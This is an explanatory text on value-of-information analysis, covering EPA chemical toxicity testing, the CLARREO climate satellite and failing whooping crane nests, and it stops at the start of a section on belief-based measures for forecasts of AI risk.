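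For an untested chemical, EPA took its prior for μₜ from 608 chemicals that regulators had already assessed. The central estimate of the harmful dose for a typical person is about 3.3 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, with a 90% range from 32 times less to 32 times more. At a middling level of exposure, the central estimate implies harm to about 12 people in a million. If the chemical were ten times as toxic, it would harm about 4,000 in a million. The average risk over all the uncertainty is much higher than the central estimate implies, at about 1%, or 10,000 in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the most toxic possibilities.

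The quick study narrows the 32-fold range to about 4.5-fold, and the long study narrows it to about 3.3-fold. The difference is small because translating a dose from rodents to people adds the same uncertainty to both studies. Neither study reduces uncertainty about exposure. The EPA took exposure estimates for 1,578 chemicals from a computer model and divided the chemicals into nine equal groups, by average exposure and by how much exposure varies between people.

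Hagiwara and colleagues considered two decision rules for the regulator. A benefit-risk regulator chooses the cut in exposure that minimizes the cost of illness plus the cost of control. A target-risk regulator ignores the cost of control. It cuts exposure by 90% if there is at least a 95% chance that the risk exceeds a target, which the EPA usually set at one in a million. If there is a 95% chance that the risk is below the target, it leaves the chemical alone. Otherwise, it asks for more data and does nothing in the meantime.

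The EPA priced each case of illness at $10,000 a year and completely eliminating exposure at $23.1 billion a year. It assumed that all 330 million people in the US were exposed and that a regulation would take effect two years after the decision. It added up the costs over 20 years, discounting at 5% a year.

### Subtracting the cost of delay

In the middle exposure group, a benefit-risk regulator who acts today cuts exposure by 78% and expects total costs of $293 billion. The table shows what each study would add, in billions of dollars.

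| | Quick study | Long study |
|---|---|---|
| EVSI if the result arrived at once | 133 | 143 |
| Cost of delay | 12 | 169 |
| Price of the test | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| ENBS | 121 | −26 |

The cost of delay is the difference between what a result would be worth today and what it will be worth when it arrives. The long study's extra accuracy is worth about $10 billion, but its extra delay costs about $156 billion. The long study's ENBS is negative, so the regulator would do better to act today than wait for the result.

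An invented example shows how the less accurate test can be the better choice. A chemical has a 30% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it does $100 million of damage a year until the regulator restricts it, and a restriction costs $40 million a year. Without a test, the regulator leaves the chemical on the market and expects $30 million of damage a year.

A quick test gives the right answer 85% of the time and takes one year. Using it, the regulator would restrict the chemical in 36% of cases and miss a harmful chemical in 4.5%. The expected cost falls to 0.36 × 40 + 0.045 × 100 = $18.9 million a year, a saving of $11.1 million. A long test gives the right answer 95% of the time, which raises the saving to $15.7 million a year, but it takes eight years. Over 20 years, without discounting or test prices:

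- Quick test: 19 years × 11.1 = $211 million
- Long test: 12 years × 15.7 = $188 million

The long test's accuracy adds $4.6 million a year, while each year of waiting for it costs $15.7 million. But the ranking is easy to reverse. If the long test took six years instead of eight, it would rank first, with a value of $220 million. Over a 30-year horizon, even the eight-year test would be worth more than the quick test, at $345 million compared with $322 million.

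### Where the long study wins

The EPA ran 306 scenarios, 153 for each kind of regulator. The long study was never the best option for the benefit-risk regulator. The quick study was best in 124 scenarios, and acting at once without either study was best in the other 29. The target-risk regulator could decide without a test in 13 scenarios. In the remaining 140, the quick study had the higher ENBS in 127 and the long study in 13.

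The long study does best when exposure is low. The average risk is then so small that a target-risk regulator needs precise evidence to be confident that the risk exceeds the target. In the group with the lowest and least variable exposure, the long study's ENBS is $15 million and the quick study's is $9 million. The EPA also added uncertainty to the quick study, in case gene activity and organ damage point to different doses. The long study then did better in three of the nine exposure groups instead of one. Across all scenarios, the long study's biggest lead was $2.7 billion and the quick study's was $12 trillion.

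The agency also ranked the studies by net benefit per dollar spent on testing, and the quick study ranked first in 139 of the 140 scenarios. This is the right measure if the testing budget is tight. One long study costs as much as 20 quick ones, which together would be worth about $180 million even in the low-exposure group. ENBS is the better guide for a single chemical that the agency can afford to test either way.

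A less accurate quick test would have done much worse. Hagiwara and colleagues compared two hypothetical tests for a chemical that can kill. Test A takes one year and leaves a 10,000-fold range of possible toxicity, while Test B takes five years and leaves a 100-fold range. Under the target-risk rule, Test A is worth $28.9 billion and Test B $23.1 billion if the regulator starts with a ten-million-fold range. If the starting range is 100,000-fold, Test A is worth $0.17 billion and Test B $1.4 billion, because Test A rarely narrows the range enough to justify action. The EPA's result therefore depends on the quick study being nearly as accurate as the long one. The agency estimated the quick study's precision from 14 chemicals and the long study's from 584 data sets.

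### What the reviewers questioned

A panel of outside scientists reviewed the draft in July 2023. In the EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Responses to Charge Questions* (2024), they judged the approach scientifically sound and the conclusion robust. They also thought the conclusion was obvious if the quick study is reliable, which a separate panel was assessing. Their doubts were mostly about the inputs. The table shows how much some of these inputs affect ENBS for the benefit-risk regulator, in billions of dollars, using the EPA's own sensitivity runs.

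| Scenario | Quick study | Long study |
|---|---|---|
| Middle exposure, main inputs | 121 | −26 |
| Lowest exposure group | 6 | 3 |
| Highest exposure group | −53 | −1,283 |
| Middle exposure, illness costs $1,000 a year | 12 | 6 |
| Middle exposure, illness costs $110,000 a year | −48 | −2,017 |
| Middle exposure, control costs at most $0.58 billion a year | −13 | −196 |

The quick study beats the thorough one in every row, but in three rows the regulator should act at once instead of testing. When a fatal outcome is valued at $110,000 a year, the agency's figure, waiting even six months costs more than the information is worth.

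The same happens if control is cheap. The EPA took its $23.1 billion figure from national air pollution programs. The panel objected that the toxicity tests concern chemicals people swallow, which may cost very different amounts to control. The $0.58 billion in the last row comes from European restrictions on individual chemicals and is 40 times lower.

Another weak point is the exposure model, which EPA acknowledged probably overestimates exposure because it assumes a chemical is in every product of the relevant kind. This inflates the estimated cost of delay. The panel suggested that in many cases better exposure data could be more cost-effective than more toxicity testing, but EPA had left that comparison out of the study. The panel also doubted that many chemicals have no relevant data at all, since scientists can often make a rough estimate from a chemical's structure.

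Time mattered most, and a panel of the EPA's Board of Scientific Counselors asked the agency to try assuming that the traditional process takes six years instead of eight. The panel's *Value of Information (VOI) Panel Virtual Meeting Summary* (2024) records a complaint that the 20-year horizon "feels arbitrary". The agency conceded that a longer horizon would shrink the quick study's advantage. In a related cost-effectiveness analysis, *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, when the horizon is short, making a test five times faster brings many times the benefit of making it five times cheaper.

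The most questionable assumption may be that the regulator does nothing while waiting. In the invented example, suppose the chemical is 80% likely to be harmful, so restricting it today is clearly right. If the regulator must leave it on the market until the long test is finished, the test loses $40 million in each of eight years and gains $5.2 million in each of the next twelve, for a total of −$258 million. If the regulator can restrict the chemical now and lift the restriction later, the long test is worth $62 million. The quick test is then worth nothing, because even a result that favors the chemical leaves a 41% chance of harm, just above the 40% at which a restriction breaks even. As with a new medical treatment, the best choice depends on whether the decision can be reversed.

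The target-risk rule has a similar problem, because much of what it counts as the value of testing is the value of acting, as it was for the cancer doctors who wanted 80% certainty. In the middle exposure group, the rule gives the quick study an ENBS of $284 billion and the long study $135 billion, measured against doing nothing, which would cost $446 billion in illness. But on the same inputs, the benefit-risk regulator could cut total costs to $293 billion today without any test.

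The agency also had an interest in the result. Its research office proposed the quick assessment, developed the VOI framework and wrote the case study, with the same contractors working on both the framework and the case study. The reviewers discussed possible bias at their meeting. Some of the EPA's choices worked against the quick study, such as treating the long study as the gold standard and counting the staff time for a traditional assessment as free. But assuming eight years of inaction strongly favored the quick study. The panel warned against using the result to justify dropping traditional assessments in other contexts.

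The EPA went ahead and posted its final methods for the quick assessment in March 2024. That June, Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024) again concluded in *EPA Value of Information Report* that a faster assessment has significant health and economic benefits. Under the final methods, the EPA may retire a quick assessment if someone later publishes traditional studies and a full assessment of the chemical. This allows a cheap test to be followed by a costly one, an approach that Yokota, Gray and colleagues (2004) had already analyzed with VOI in *Tiered Chemical Testing*.

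*Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, by Simon, Ryman and Becker, used the framework to argue for a default safe dose, which is faster than either test because it requires no new animal study. It found that the default had a lower cost of delay and a higher return than both the quick and the thorough test in all nine exposure groups. Becker works for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, and had served on the EPA's review panel.

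## What a better climate satellite would be worth

Waiting for evidence is also costly in climate policy, and the wait can last decades. Temperatures and clouds vary naturally from year to year and satellite instruments drift, so scientists need a long record to tell whether a trend is real and how steep it is. A more accurate instrument would shorten the wait, and economists and NASA scientists have tried to estimate what the saved years are worth.

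CLARREO (the Climate Absolute Radiance and Refractivity Observatory) is a proposed set of orbiting instruments accurate enough to calibrate other satellites. *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues, 2014) estimates that it would be worth $2 trillion to $30 trillion more than existing satellites, depending on the details of the decision.

### From a trend to a sum of money

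The main unknown is climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw a value for climate sensitivity from the distribution that the US government used to estimate the damage done by carbon emissions.
2. Put it into DICE, an economic model of climate change, with emissions continuing as usual. The model gives the warming in each decade.
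3. Find the year in which each observing system could be 95% confident that warming exceeds 0.2 °C per decade.
4. Assume that the world switches to a path with lower emissions in that year.
5. Add up the damages avoided, discounting later ones.
6. Subtract the total for the existing satellites from the total for CLARREO. Repeat for other values of climate sensitivity and take the average.

The third step depends on how fast a longer record reduces the uncertainty. If σ is the uncertainty in the yearly trend after t years of observation,

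σ² = 12 × (v + c + o) / t³

where v comes from natural variability, c from calibration errors and o from gaps in what the satellite sees on its orbit. The system triggers the switch when the warming it observes exceeds 0.2 °C per decade by at least 1.65 × 10σ. Because t is cubed, the sum in brackets has to fall to an eighth to halve the wait.

The largest source of uncertainty about climate sensitivity is how much more or less sunlight low clouds will reflect as the planet warms. *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) compares how long CLARREO and the existing instruments would need to measure this change. The time depends on the sum of natural variability and measurement errors. Natural variability contributes 0.29, which no instrument can reduce. Calibration errors add 10 with the existing instruments but only 0.23 with CLARREO.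 With CLARREO's small orbital error included, its sum is 0.56, compared with 10.29 for the existing system, so the existing system needs about 2.6 times as long to reach the same certainty. In the cases where CLARREO would trigger in 2040, after 20 years, the existing system would trigger between 2070 and 2080.

The gap is smaller for temperature. *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) calculates that CLARREO would trigger in 2040 if climate sensitivity were between 3.4 and 4.7 °C, while the existing satellites would do so only if sensitivity were above 8.5 °C. Neither would trigger in the period studied if sensitivity were below about 2 °C.

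### What the discount rate does to the answer

The 2014 study counted only damages. The 2016 temperature study also subtracted the cost of cutting emissions, and it considered three emissions paths the world could switch to. One is the optimal path in DICE if climate sensitivity is 3 °C. Another is designed to limit warming to 2.5 °C. The third has the steep cuts of the Stern Review, a report for the British government. The table shows how much more CLARREO is worth than the existing satellites, in trillions of 2008 dollars.

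| Response to the trigger | 2.5% discount rate | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE path, damages only (2014) | 17.6 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| DICE path | 9.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 °C path | 15.4 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Stern path | 14.7 | 6.5 | −1.2 |
| Best path, chosen at the trigger | 16.7 | 9.0 | 1.07 |

The value is negative at a 5% discount rate because the Stern cuts cost more than the damage they prevent, so a better satellite only makes the world start a bad policy sooner. This doesn't contradict the theorem that free information cannot hurt, because the theorem assumes the world can choose its response. When it can, the value is positive again. At 3%, being able to choose raises the value only from $8.3 trillion, the value of always switching to the 2.5 °C path, to $9.0 trillion, so nearly all the value comes from acting earlier.

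A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ today at a discount rate of r. One trillion dollars of damage 80 years from now counts as $139 billion at 2.5%, $94 billion at 3% and $20 billion at 5%. Raising the rate from 2.5% to 5% divides the present value of this damage by about seven and the satellite's value by almost 16. The satellite's value falls more because the world pays for emissions cuts before it gets the benefits, so a higher rate shrinks the benefits more than the costs. Economists have not agreed on a rate, so Cooke and colleagues report results for all three.

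The cloud measurements are worth $38.8 trillion, $19.9 trillion and $2.0 trillion at the three rates, about twice as much as the temperature measurements. Adding the two sets of figures would be wrong because either measurement could trigger the same switch.

*Climate change observation accuracy* (Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) estimates that an advanced climate observing system would cost the world an extra $10 billion a year, which has a present value of $200 billion to $250 billion over 30 years. The paper quotes a return of $50 per dollar, based on the damages-only figure of $11.7 trillion. The $9.0 trillion figure gives a return of $36 to $45 per dollar. The costs and benefits are for a complete observing system, of which CLARREO would be one part.

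The published damage estimates seem inconsistent. On the Stern path, annual damages fall to zero by 2095, although the planet is still 1.7 °C warmer than before industrialization. With emissions as usual, warming of 1.8 °C in 2045 does $2.3 trillion of damage a year. If the calculation used these figures, it overstates how much damage a switch would avoid.

### Would governments act on the trigger?

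All these values assume that governments carry on as usual until the trigger and then change course at once. Cooke and colleagues say this is "not a prediction of societal behavior" and compare it to a thought experiment in physics. But the result depends on it. Suppose there is only a probability p that governments respond, whichever system triggers. If they don't respond, emissions are the same with either system and CLARREO adds nothing. If V is its value when they do respond,

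value = p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V

The table applies this to the temperature study, in billions of dollars. It subtracts a system cost of $250 billion at the 3% rate and $154 billion at 5%. The 5% figure is the present value of $10 billion a year for 30 years.

| Chance that governments respond | Value at 3% | Minus cost | Value at 5% | Minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,000 | 8,750 | 1,070 | 916 |
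| 50% | 4,500 | 4,250 | 535 | 381 |
| 10% | 900 | 650 | 107 | −47 |
| 1% | 90 | −160 | 11 | −143 |

The system pays for itself if the chance is above 2.8% at the lower rate, or about 14% at the higher one. Someone quite cynical about governments could still support it at 3%, but not because they expected a $9 trillion benefit.

The value is proportional to p only if governments are equally likely to respond to either system. At a 3% discount rate, switching to the 2.5 °C path has a net benefit of $50.9 trillion when CLARREO triggers it and $42.6 trillion when the existing satellites do. If governments have a 50% chance of responding to either system, CLARREO is worth $4.2 trillion. If its greater accuracy raises that chance to 51% for CLARREO alone, it is worth $4.7 trillion, so its ability to persuade governments could matter as much as the information it gives them.

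The assumed response is also implausibly fast. A switch to the Stern path in 2045 would immediately cut annual emissions from 16.7 billion tonnes of carbon to 4.2 billion. Real cuts would take years and so prevent less damage.

A more basic problem is that carrying on as usual is a poor choice even before the trigger. Emissions in 2015 are already lower on the DICE path, at 9.0 billion tonnes instead of 10.5 billion. Much of the satellite's value therefore comes from ending a delay that the 95% rule creates. In the 2014 study, raising the required confidence to 97.5% increased the satellite's value from $11.7 trillion to $14.2 trillion at a 3% discount rate. The satellite looks more valuable when governments are more reluctant to act, provided that they eventually do. Estimates based on other thresholds for action, including those that AI companies set for adding safeguards, may also count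 the value of ending a delay that the threshold itself creates.

Governments can also learn from other instruments. The temperature study compares CLARREO only with existing satellites, but *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* (Mori and Shiogama, 2018) estimates that by 2039 the current network of surface temperature measurements will remove more than 60% of the uncertainty about warming in the 2090s. If governments would act on those measurements, the satellite is worth less than the temperature study suggests. This objection is weaker for the cloud study, since thermometers do not measure clouds.

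### Why early knowledge can be worth little

Nordhaus and Popp (1996), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, estimated that resolving the uncertainties about climate change one year earlier would be worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion. In the 2014 satellite study, delaying the launch by a year costs about $250 billion, roughly a hundred times as much, even though the satellite would provide information about only part of the problem. Different assumptions about damages and discounting may explain some of the gap, but the baseline probably matters a great deal. VOI analysis normally compares acting on the information with making the best choice without it, whereas the satellite studies compare acting on the information with carrying on as usual.

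An invented example shows why the value can be small when the baseline is a sensible policy. In this example, the world can still make deeper emissions cuts later. The figures are total costs in trillions of dollars.

| | Low sensitivity (80%) | High sensitivity (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest cuts this decade | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Deep cuts this decade | 7 | 11 | 7.8 |

Modest cuts are the better policy for this decade whether climate sensitivity is high or low, even though high sensitivity is much worse. Learning the sensitivity today is therefore worth nothing for this decision. It will be valuable later, when the world has to decide whether to make deeper cuts.

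Climate sensitivity may also be the wrong thing to measure first. Nordhaus and Popp found that 75% of the value of better knowledge came from learning about damages and the cost of cutting emissions. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* likewise found that learning climate sensitivity changed the best emissions policy considerably less than learning how steeply damages rise with temperature.

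That ranking can change if governments aim for a temperature limit instead of weighing costs against benefits. Climate sensitivity then determines how much they can emit. Mori and Shiogama found that knowing it perfectly would be worth $116 trillion over the century with a limit of 2.5 °C and $528 trillion with a limit of 2 °C. These totals are undiscounted, so they can't be compared with the satellite figures. The model also couldn't meet the 2 °C limit for the two highest values of climate sensitivity, so the researchers relaxed it to 2.5 °C in those cases. The value is higher with the stricter limit because, without better knowledge, the model has to cut emissions as if climate sensitivity might be high, and those cuts are expensive if it turns out to be low.

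### When the damage cannot be undone

Suppose that in the invented example, modest cuts would push a highly sensitive climate past a tipping point, causing another $30 trillion of permanent damage. The expected cost of modest cuts rises to $11.2 trillion, so deep cuts become the better choice, with an expected cost of $7.8 trillion. If governments knew the sensitivity, they could choose modest cuts when it was low and deep cuts when it was high, for an expected cost of $5.4 trillion. Knowing the sensitivity is therefore worth $2.4 trillion, but only if governments learn it before the decade's emissions do their damage, and they should make deep cuts until then.

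*The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (Webster, 2000) showed that the prospect of better science can justify either more or less action today, although people often cite it as a reason for governments to delay cutting emissions. It has no effect unless today's emissions change the cost of emitting or cutting a little more in the future. In most models of the time, today's emissions barely changed that cost, because one decade adds little to the carbon dioxide already in the air and damages were never bad enough for anyone to want to remove it. A tipping point can create that link. So can long-lived investments, but these may favor waiting, since a country cannot easily recover what it has spent on an unnecessary power plant.

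Most researchers think the irreversible damage matters more than the benefit of waiting to learn. O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues (2006), in *Learning and climate change*, reported a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not justify postponing emissions cuts. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly concludes from the economic literature that, with realistic assumptions, irreversibility usually outweighs the benefit of waiting.

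The knowledge may also come too slowly. According to *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025), another 80 years of observations might not pin down climate sensitivity if it is high, because the ocean takes so long to warm, though warming over the next few decades is easier to predict. *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy* (Webster, Jakobovits and Norton, 2008) also found that uncertainty about the ocean slows learning, unless scientists use other evidence such as sea level. This slow learning matters for the satellite studies, which assume that the rate of warming reveals the sensitivity and find early detection most valuable when sensitivity is high. They also assume that by 2020 scientists would have greatly reduced the uncertainty about aerosols, particles in the air that mask some of the warming.

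### What happened to CLARREO

NASA went ahead with a cheap demonstration, the CLARREO Pathfinder, which it planned to send to the International Space Station in 2020. The Pathfinder launched on May 15, 2026 and reached its mounting on the outside of the station a week later, according to NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* (2026). DTU Space's *DTU technology key to new climate mission on the International Space Station* (2026) attributes a postponement to a queue for SpaceX rockets.

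The Pathfinder's instrument measures reflected sunlight, which is relevant to the cloud study. The full mission would also have an infrared instrument for measuring temperature. NASA expects the Pathfinder to be five to ten times more accurate than existing sensors, but in 2016 planned to operate it for only one or two years. Detecting a trend would take 10 to 40 years, so the Pathfinder can show that the technology works but cannot produce the trillions of dollars in value that the studies estimate. That value depends on a complete observing system, and the cloud study estimates that starting one in 2030 instead of 2020 would reduce its value, at a 3% discount rate, from $19.9 trillion to $14.2 trillion.

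## Which explanation to test first when experts disagree about failing crane nests

The cancer, chemical and climate analyses could all draw on data or an established model. In 2009, the manager of the Necedah National Wildlife Refuge in Wisconsin had little of either. Since 2001, a partnership of public agencies and non-profit groups had been releasing captive-bred whooping cranes, an endangered species, at the refuge to start a new migratory population. The adults survived well but kept abandoning their eggs. By the end of spring 2009, they had built 41 nests, and only one chick had lived long enough to fly.

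Crane experts disagreed about why the nests were failing, and different causes called for different remedies. In *Which uncertainty?*, Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011) used the experts' judgement to calculate which explanation was most worth testing.

### Turning opinions into numbers

The researchers ran a four-day workshop at the refuge in March 2009. They used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from experts when data are lacking, which people also use to study risks from AI. Ten experts took part in the predictions:

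1. The experts listed 34 possible reasons for the failures. Each expert spread 34 points among them, and the eight reasons with the most points went forward.
2. Each expert spread 40 points over those eight, heard the others' evidence and could then revise. The average share of the points became the probability of each explanation.
3. The refuge's managers drew up seven strategies by asking what would work best if each explanation were true.
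4. Each expert predicted what every strategy would achieve under every explanation. They made separate predictions for the number of breeding pairs, the young fledged per pair, adult survival and the birds' condition before migration, which comes to 224 predictions each. They answered alone, discussed the results as a group, revised, and did a final round by email.
5. The experts weighted the four measures, putting 60% of the weight on young fledged. The researchers then combined the average predictions into one score, from 0 (worst on every measure) to 1 (best on every measure).

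Restoring the refuge's meadows, with extra food for the birds in the meantime, had the highest expected score, 0.590. The table compares it with the best strategy under each explanation.

| Explanation | Probability | Score if managers restore meadows | Best strategy if the explanation is true | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive birds off their nests | 29.1% | 0.373 | Stop removing eggs: 0.589 | 0.0629 |
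| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | 0.992 | Restore meadows: 0.992 | 0 |
| Costumed humans reared the parents | 11.9% | 0.429 | Keep people away: 0.485 | 0.0067 |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | 0.363 | Swap eggs: 0.740 | 0.0377 |
| Birds are too young | 9.4% | 0.735 | Restore meadows: 0.735 | 0 |
| Too little food all year | 6.6% | 0.792 | Restore meadows: 0.792 | 0 |
| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | 0.466 | Restore meadows: 0.466 | 0 |
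| Biologists remove eggs too readily | 4.4% | 0.436 | Swap eggs: 0.662 | 0.0099 |

"Swap eggs" means replacing the eggs in a nest with ones closer to hatching, so the parents don't have to sit as long. The last column adds up to the EVPI, 0.117. For black flies, the calculation is 0.291 × (0.589 − 0.373) = 0.0629.

Each figure in the last column is also the EVPPI of testing that explanation alone. If the test confirms black flies, the manager switches strategy and gains 0.216. If it rules them out, restoring meadows is still the best choice. The EVPPIs add up to the EVPI here only because ruling out a single explanation never makes the manager switch.

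Black flies accounted for 54% of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) and human disturbance for 32%. A food shortage on the refuge was more than twice as likely a cause as disturbance, but testing for it was worth nothing because the manager would restore the meadows anyway. Black flies were both the most likely cause and the one most worth testing, so someone who ranked the tests by probability would have chosen the right one first, but would then have tested for a food shortage before disturbance.

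The analysis also indicates what to measure. Perfect information would raise the expected number of young fledged per pair from 0.185 to 0.232, but would barely affect adult survival or body condition. It would not affect the number of breeding pairs, because restoring meadows is best for that under all eight explanations. Runge and colleagues did not convert these gains into money, but they thought the information was clearly worth more than it would cost, given how much people value whooping cranes. Without a monetary value for the gains, the method can rank the tests but cannot give their ENBS.

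### Choosing an action for what it will teach

The manager could change strategy every year and learn from the results. Fisheries scientists developed this approach, called adaptive management, in the 1970s. Passive adaptive management means taking the action that looks best today and updating the probabilities as results come in, while active adaptive management allows an action that looks worse if the manager would learn more from it.

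The manager would have learned little from restoring meadows. It scores 0.373 if flies are the cause and 0.363 if people are, a difference too small to notice in the field. Stopping egg removal scores 0.589 if flies are the cause and 0.168 if people are, so the manager could tell the two causes apart with even a rough measurement.

Runge and colleagues calculated the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for each strategy, treating the strategy's results as the sample. Killing flies had the highest EVSI if the score could be measured with a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, and its EVSI was then more than 60% of the expected value of perfect information. With larger measurement errors, stopping egg removal was the most informative strategy, followed closely by swapping eggs.

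Learning this way gives a worse expected result in the meantime. Stopping egg removal has an expected score of 0.331, which is 0.259 lower than the score for restoring meadows. If one year of it revealed the true cause, the manager would gain an average of 0.117 in every later year and recover the loss during the third of those years. If the year's results were worth only half as much, recovery would take until the fifth. In practice, restored meadows take years to have an effect, and Runge and colleagues left such delays out of their analysis.

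### What the managers did

A biologist at the refuge had proposed the black fly explanation in 2008, and staff had been trapping insects ever since, so it is unclear how far the VOI analysis prompted what followed. *A hierarchical nest survival model integrating incomplete temporally varying covariates* (Converse, Royle and colleagues, 2013) compared the trap counts with the fate of 34 nests in 2009 and 2010. It estimated that a first nest had a 95% chance of surviving each day without flies, and a 90% chance with average numbers of the most common species. Over 30 days of incubation, these rates give about a 21% chance of hatching without flies and 4% with them.

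In 2011 and 2012, the partnership treated two nearby rivers with a soil bacterium that suppresses black flies. The birds were also gaining experience, which might have explained any improvement, so the partnership then stopped treatment for a year. The International Crane Foundation's *Partnership Study on Nesting Success of Eastern Migratory Whooping Cranes* reports that 20 pairs nested in the spring without treatment, and 17 of them abandoned their nests within four days, amid dense clouds of flies.

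*Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure* (Barzen, Converse and colleagues, 2018) found that suppressing the flies doubled the chance of hatching and that nesting experience made no difference. The study did not test human disturbance, the explanation with the second-highest value of information.

The experts were therefore right to suspect flies, but too optimistic about the benefit of killing them. They had predicted that, if flies were the cause, killing them would raise the number of young fledged per pair from 0.07 to 0.20. Barzen and colleagues found that better hatching did not improve overall reproductive success. Across the whole population, 13 chicks hatched in the two treated years and only two fledged, according to Gordon, Laack and colleagues (2026), in *EMP Field Team Annual Report 2025*.

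After confirming the cause, managers still had to decide what to do about it. As Adler, Barzen and colleagues (2018) point out in *The dilemma of pest suppression in the conservation of endangered species*, the flies are a native species with important ecological functions. Managers used two measures that were not among the seven strategies. From 2011, they released birds in eastern Wisconsin, where the partnership had identified suitable wetlands with few of these flies (WCEP, 2011). From 2014, they also took the eggs from first nests when the flies emerged, so that the pairs would lay again once the flies had gone.

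This second measure is almost the opposite of stopping egg removal, the strategy that scored best under the black fly explanation. *Renesting Propensity of Reintroduced Eastern Migratory Whooping Cranes* (2025) found that 69% of pairs whose eggs were removed nested again, compared with 27% of pairs whose nests failed naturally. The difference was no longer statistically clear after accounting for the female's age, the region and the date.

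Between 2005 and 2009, 3 of 41 nests (7%) produced a chick. From 2014 to 2025, 135 of 345 did (39%), although older birds may explain part of the improvement. But only 33 of the 181 chicks that hatched in those later years fledged. In January 2026, the population had 66 birds, down from about 86 in October 2009, even though the partnership was still releasing captive-reared cranes.

### How much depends on the experts' answers

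Some of the 2009 predictions are hard to explain. Even assuming that black flies were causing the nest failures, the experts expected leaving eggs alone to work better than killing flies. Runge and colleagues suggested that the experts might have been tired or misunderstood some questions, and thought another round of review would have helped.

That one answer determines which test ranks first. If leaving eggs alone worked no better than killing flies, the value of testing for flies would fall from 0.063 to 0.015, and disturbance would become the explanation most worth testing.

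The predictions would make more sense if two pairs of rows were swapped, black flies with egg removal and costume rearing with disturbance. For example, managers devised egg swapping as a remedy for costume rearing, but it scores best in the disturbance row. Runge and colleagues do not suggest a mix-up. If there was one, flies would still rank first, but disturbance would account for about 4% of the EVPI instead of 32%.

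Which explanation to test first also depends on how likely each one is. With the published scores, testing for disturbance is worth more than testing for flies if disturbance is more than 57% as likely as flies. The experts' average probabilities made it 34% as likely. Most of the experts came from the partnership, and three of the eight explanations (costume rearing, egg removal and disturbance) involved its own methods at least in part. These three account for 26% of the probability but 46% of the EVPI. If the experts underrated them out of reluctance to blame themselves, testing them was worth more than calculated. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* also warns about overconfidence, and about topics on which nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction.

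Averaging the experts' answers also affects the estimated value of information. Suppose one expert is certain that flies are the cause and another is certain that it is disturbance. Neither would pay for a test, because each expects to learn nothing. A manager who trusts them equally gives each cause a 50% chance, so learning the true cause is worth 0.17, more than the EVPI for the whole panel. The manager should therefore use the experts' disagreement to work out whether a test is worthwhile, rather than ask them.

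### Causes that nobody listed

All eight explanations were about why nests failed. Only four chicks had hatched in the wild by the end of spring 2009, so the experts had little reason to ask why chicks die. Chick deaths are now a major obstacle. Thompson, Caven and colleagues (2025), in *Whooping Crane Chick Survival in the Reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population*, report that 36 of the 194 chicks that hatched between 2006 and 2023 fledged (19%), compared with 36% in the self-sustaining population that breeds in Canada. Almost a third died within a week of first being seen. Chicks did better if their parents had nested together for longer and if they had no sibling. Whether humans or cranes had reared the parents made no significant difference, though few chicks so far have parents reared by the newer methods.

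The experts' predictions of how many young would fledge implicitly accounted for chick deaths. But because none of the listed explanations was about those deaths, the analysis could not assign any value to investigating them.

Runge and colleagues recognized that the EVPI may be too high if the truth is a mixture of the listed causes, and too low if it lies far outside the list. They knew of no way to calculate the value of resolving an uncertainty that nobody can describe.

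An analyst can still roughly allow for a cause that nobody has named. Suppose the experts had given "something else" a 20% probability. If that were the true explanation, restoring meadows might score 0.4 and the right remedy 0.7, so finding the cause would be worth 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06. The value of testing for flies would fall to 0.05, because flies would be a fifth less likely. Open-ended work, such as filming nests and examining dead chicks, could then be worth more than testing any named explanation, provided it had a good chance of finding the cause. These scores are invented, but leaving "something else" off the list amounts to assuming that finding it has no value.

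Experts can also revise the list as evidence comes in. According to *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020), uncertainty about the causes was still substantial in 2015, and a new round of expert judgement produced revised explanations and new VOI estimates. Converse, Strobel and Barzen (2019), in *Reproductive failure in the Eastern Migratory Population*, describe separate analyses for nest success and chick survival. Duden's popular account, *Nesting's Not Easy* (2017), lists the explanations rated most valuable to test: black flies, genetics and costume rearing for nests, and predation, inexperience and genetics for chicks. Genetics was not among the eight explanations in 2009, so it had no value in that analysis. Human disturbance, which ranked second then, is not on Duden's list.

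## Which questions would change forecasters' minds about AI risk

People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe often have no particular decision in mind, unlike the refuge manager, who had a set of strategies to choose from once someone found the cause the crane experts disagreed about. But people who disagree about AI risk can still say what evidence would change their estimates. Forecasting researchers have used belief-based VOI to find the questions whose answers would change those estimates most.

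### Measuring a change of mind

A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is entropy. If p is the probability of yes, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose that some earlier event has probability q, and that the forecaster's estimate would become p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it didn't. The belief-based VOI of learning whether it happens is the expected fall in entropy:

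VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

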